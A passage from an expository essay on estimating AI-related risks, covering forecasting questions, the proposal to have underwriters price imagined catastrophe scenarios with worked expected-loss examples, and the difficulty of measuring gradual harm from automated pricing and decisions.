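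The ministry can learn from other forecasts before the year is over. If independent forecasters put the chance of such a report at 30% instead of 14%, the ministry has either misjudged how informative the report would be or underestimated the danger. To match their forecast without changing its other numbers, it would have to raise its estimate of the chance that failures spread easily from 20% to about 56%. The main advantage of joining the two methods is that a disagreement about a dated question leads to a specific disagreement about the scenario.

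The wording of a question can also make it resolve incorrectly. A cloud firm might have exactly this problem but never publish a report, and the question would then resolve to "no". Averaging over many questions reduces this risk, but writing and answering them used to be expensive. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

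AI is making this much cheaper. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A ministry could therefore get good forecasts for a hundred links in a story for little more than the cost of writing the questions.

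Alexander adds that researchers don't yet know how well AI handles conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else happened first. Scenarios depend most on these questions, since each step in a story is conditional on the steps before it. They are also hard to score. If forecasters estimate how a rival cloud firm would respond to a two-day failure at Amazon, nobody can check the estimate unless such a failure happens.

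### Pricing disasters that haven't happened

A question map covers only events that someone has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from this problem and divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined yet. Writing new stories moves events from the third group to the second, where experts can price the risk.

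Their model is an exercise the US Treasury already sets for insurers. In one scenario, a car bomb with 100 pounds of explosive and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The instructions include the wind speed and the districts under the cloud. No such attack has happened, but each insurer has to estimate what it would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

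Carpenter and colleagues want to do the same for AI. An agency, which could be a government office, an insurer or a charity, writes a detailed story about a catastrophe. A separate community of underwriters, the experts who price insurance, then estimates how likely the catastrophe is and how much it would cost. The agency combines these estimates with those for events that have happened, publishes the story and the new total, and repeats the process with another story.

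They describe the losses from each type of catastrophe *k* with this formula:

*X*ₖₜ = αₖ*t* + σₖ*w*(*t*) − (*Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ)

*X*ₖₜ is the running balance after *t* years. The first term, αₖ*t*, is a steady trend, and σₖ*w*(*t*) adds small random ups and downs. Each *Z* is the loss from one catastrophe, and *n* is the number of catastrophes so far. Catastrophes arrive at an average rate of λₖ per year, so if the average loss is ξₖ, the expected loss per year (frequency times severity) is λₖξₖ.

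Suppose the underwriters have priced three types of catastrophe.

| Type | Yearly chance | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | $10 billion | $0.2 billion |
| B | 1% | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| C | 0.5% | $1,000 billion | $5 billion |
| Total | | | $6.2 billion |

Type C, the rarest catastrophe, accounts for four fifths of the expected loss. If nobody had imagined it, the total would be $1.2 billion. An analyst who doesn't write scenarios might still notice type *k* with probability πₖ, in which case the average error in the analyst's estimate is the sum of (πₖ − 1)λₖξₖ. If the analyst has a 30% chance of noticing type C and is certain to notice the others, the average error is −0.7 × $5 billion, or −$3.5 billion.

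The total depends just as strongly on the probability of type C, which nobody can check. If the underwriters put it at 1% instead of 0.5%, the expected loss rises from $6.2 billion to $11.2 billion. Even a century without such a catastrophe would be weak evidence for either figure, because a century like that has a 61% chance of occurring if the yearly risk is 0.5% and a 37% chance if it is 1%.

Carpenter and colleagues separate the writers from the underwriters so that the underwriters can judge each story sceptically. This is a good precaution because writers tend to believe their own plots. But the underwriters also have to read the story, and the experiments on floods and on the future of Canada suggest that a detailed story with clear causes will seem too likely to them as well. One safeguard, as with the Citrini memo, is to have a second group of underwriters estimate the chance of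 any loss above $1,000 billion before reading the story.

The estimate of what analysts miss by not speculating also depends on how the agency classifies stories. Carpenter and colleagues average over stories of the same type, then add the results across types. Two stories that each imply an expected loss of $5 billion therefore contribute $5 billion if the agency considers them one type of catastrophe and $10 billion if it considers them two.

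Mathematically, more stories improve the estimate if underwriters' mistakes cancel out on average. Most of a sceptic's objections would be to that assumption. Carpenter and colleagues do consider underwriters who are too anxious, and accept that one exaggerated estimate could lead a regulator to ban a technology without good reason. They say the best way to find out whether the method is useful is to try it.

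They also suggest stopping when another round would cost more than the expected value of a better estimate and of any protective measures the story inspires. The first rounds should usually be the most valuable, since analysts who don't write stories gradually hear about the same dangers anyway. Some stories may have to remain secret, because terrorists or a misaligned AI could learn from them.

### Harm that has no date

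This approach works best for events that happen on a particular day, such as a bomb or an outage, but harm from many separate automated decisions often builds up gradually. Carpenter and colleagues deliberately leave slow changes out of their estimates. In their formula, gradual harm belongs to the trend, αₖ*t*, which the underwriters never revise.

The omission can be large. Suppose pricing software raises prices slightly across an economy, costing shoppers $20 billion a year. After ten years they have lost $200 billion, more than three times the $62 billion expected from the three catastrophes in the table. The method would leave out this entire loss because no catastrophe has occurred.

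Slow harm can also make sudden harm worse. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, years of small damage leave society too weak to recover from a shock. Carpenter and colleagues assume that catastrophes arrive independently and at a constant rate, although they accept that real ones may cluster or trigger one another. If ten years of growing dependence on AI raised the yearly chance of type C from 0.5% to 1.5%, the total expected loss would rise from $6.2 billion to $16.2 billion a year. An agency could roughly estimate this effect by asking underwriters to price the same scenario twice, once for today's economy and once for one in which AI makes most business decisions, and taking the difference.

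Resolvable questions are better suited to slow harm because they can be about a level on a given date instead of an event. For example, forecasters could ask whether labour's share of US income will be below 50% in 2030. But a fall from 50.1% to 49.9% would change the answer with little effect on people's lives, while a fall from 60% to 51% would not change it. Forecasters can avoid this problem by giving a range of values for several dates, similar to the range of dates that Lifland and colleagues gave in August for automated coding.

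Measuring a level still doesn't show what caused it. Sensors on Braess's road could show whether the average trip takes more than 75 minutes, but not whether the new link is the cause. The city would have to close the link for a few weeks to find out. If German petrol stations have higher margins in 2028, pricing software may be responsible, or oil prices may have fallen faster than pump prices. A better question would compare stations whose local rivals all use such software with stations whose rivals don't. Resolving it would currently take a research project, because even Assad and her colleagues had to infer which stations used the software.

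Good forecasting questions about accumulated harm require measurements that mostly don't exist yet. Carpenter and colleagues point out that medicine needed more than a century to develop the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems for counting the side effects of drugs. Governments could start with figures that companies could record fairly easily, such as how many prices, purchases and job applications their software decides each year without a person's approval. Forecasters could then predict those figures, and researchers could check whether the harms in the scenarios rise with them.
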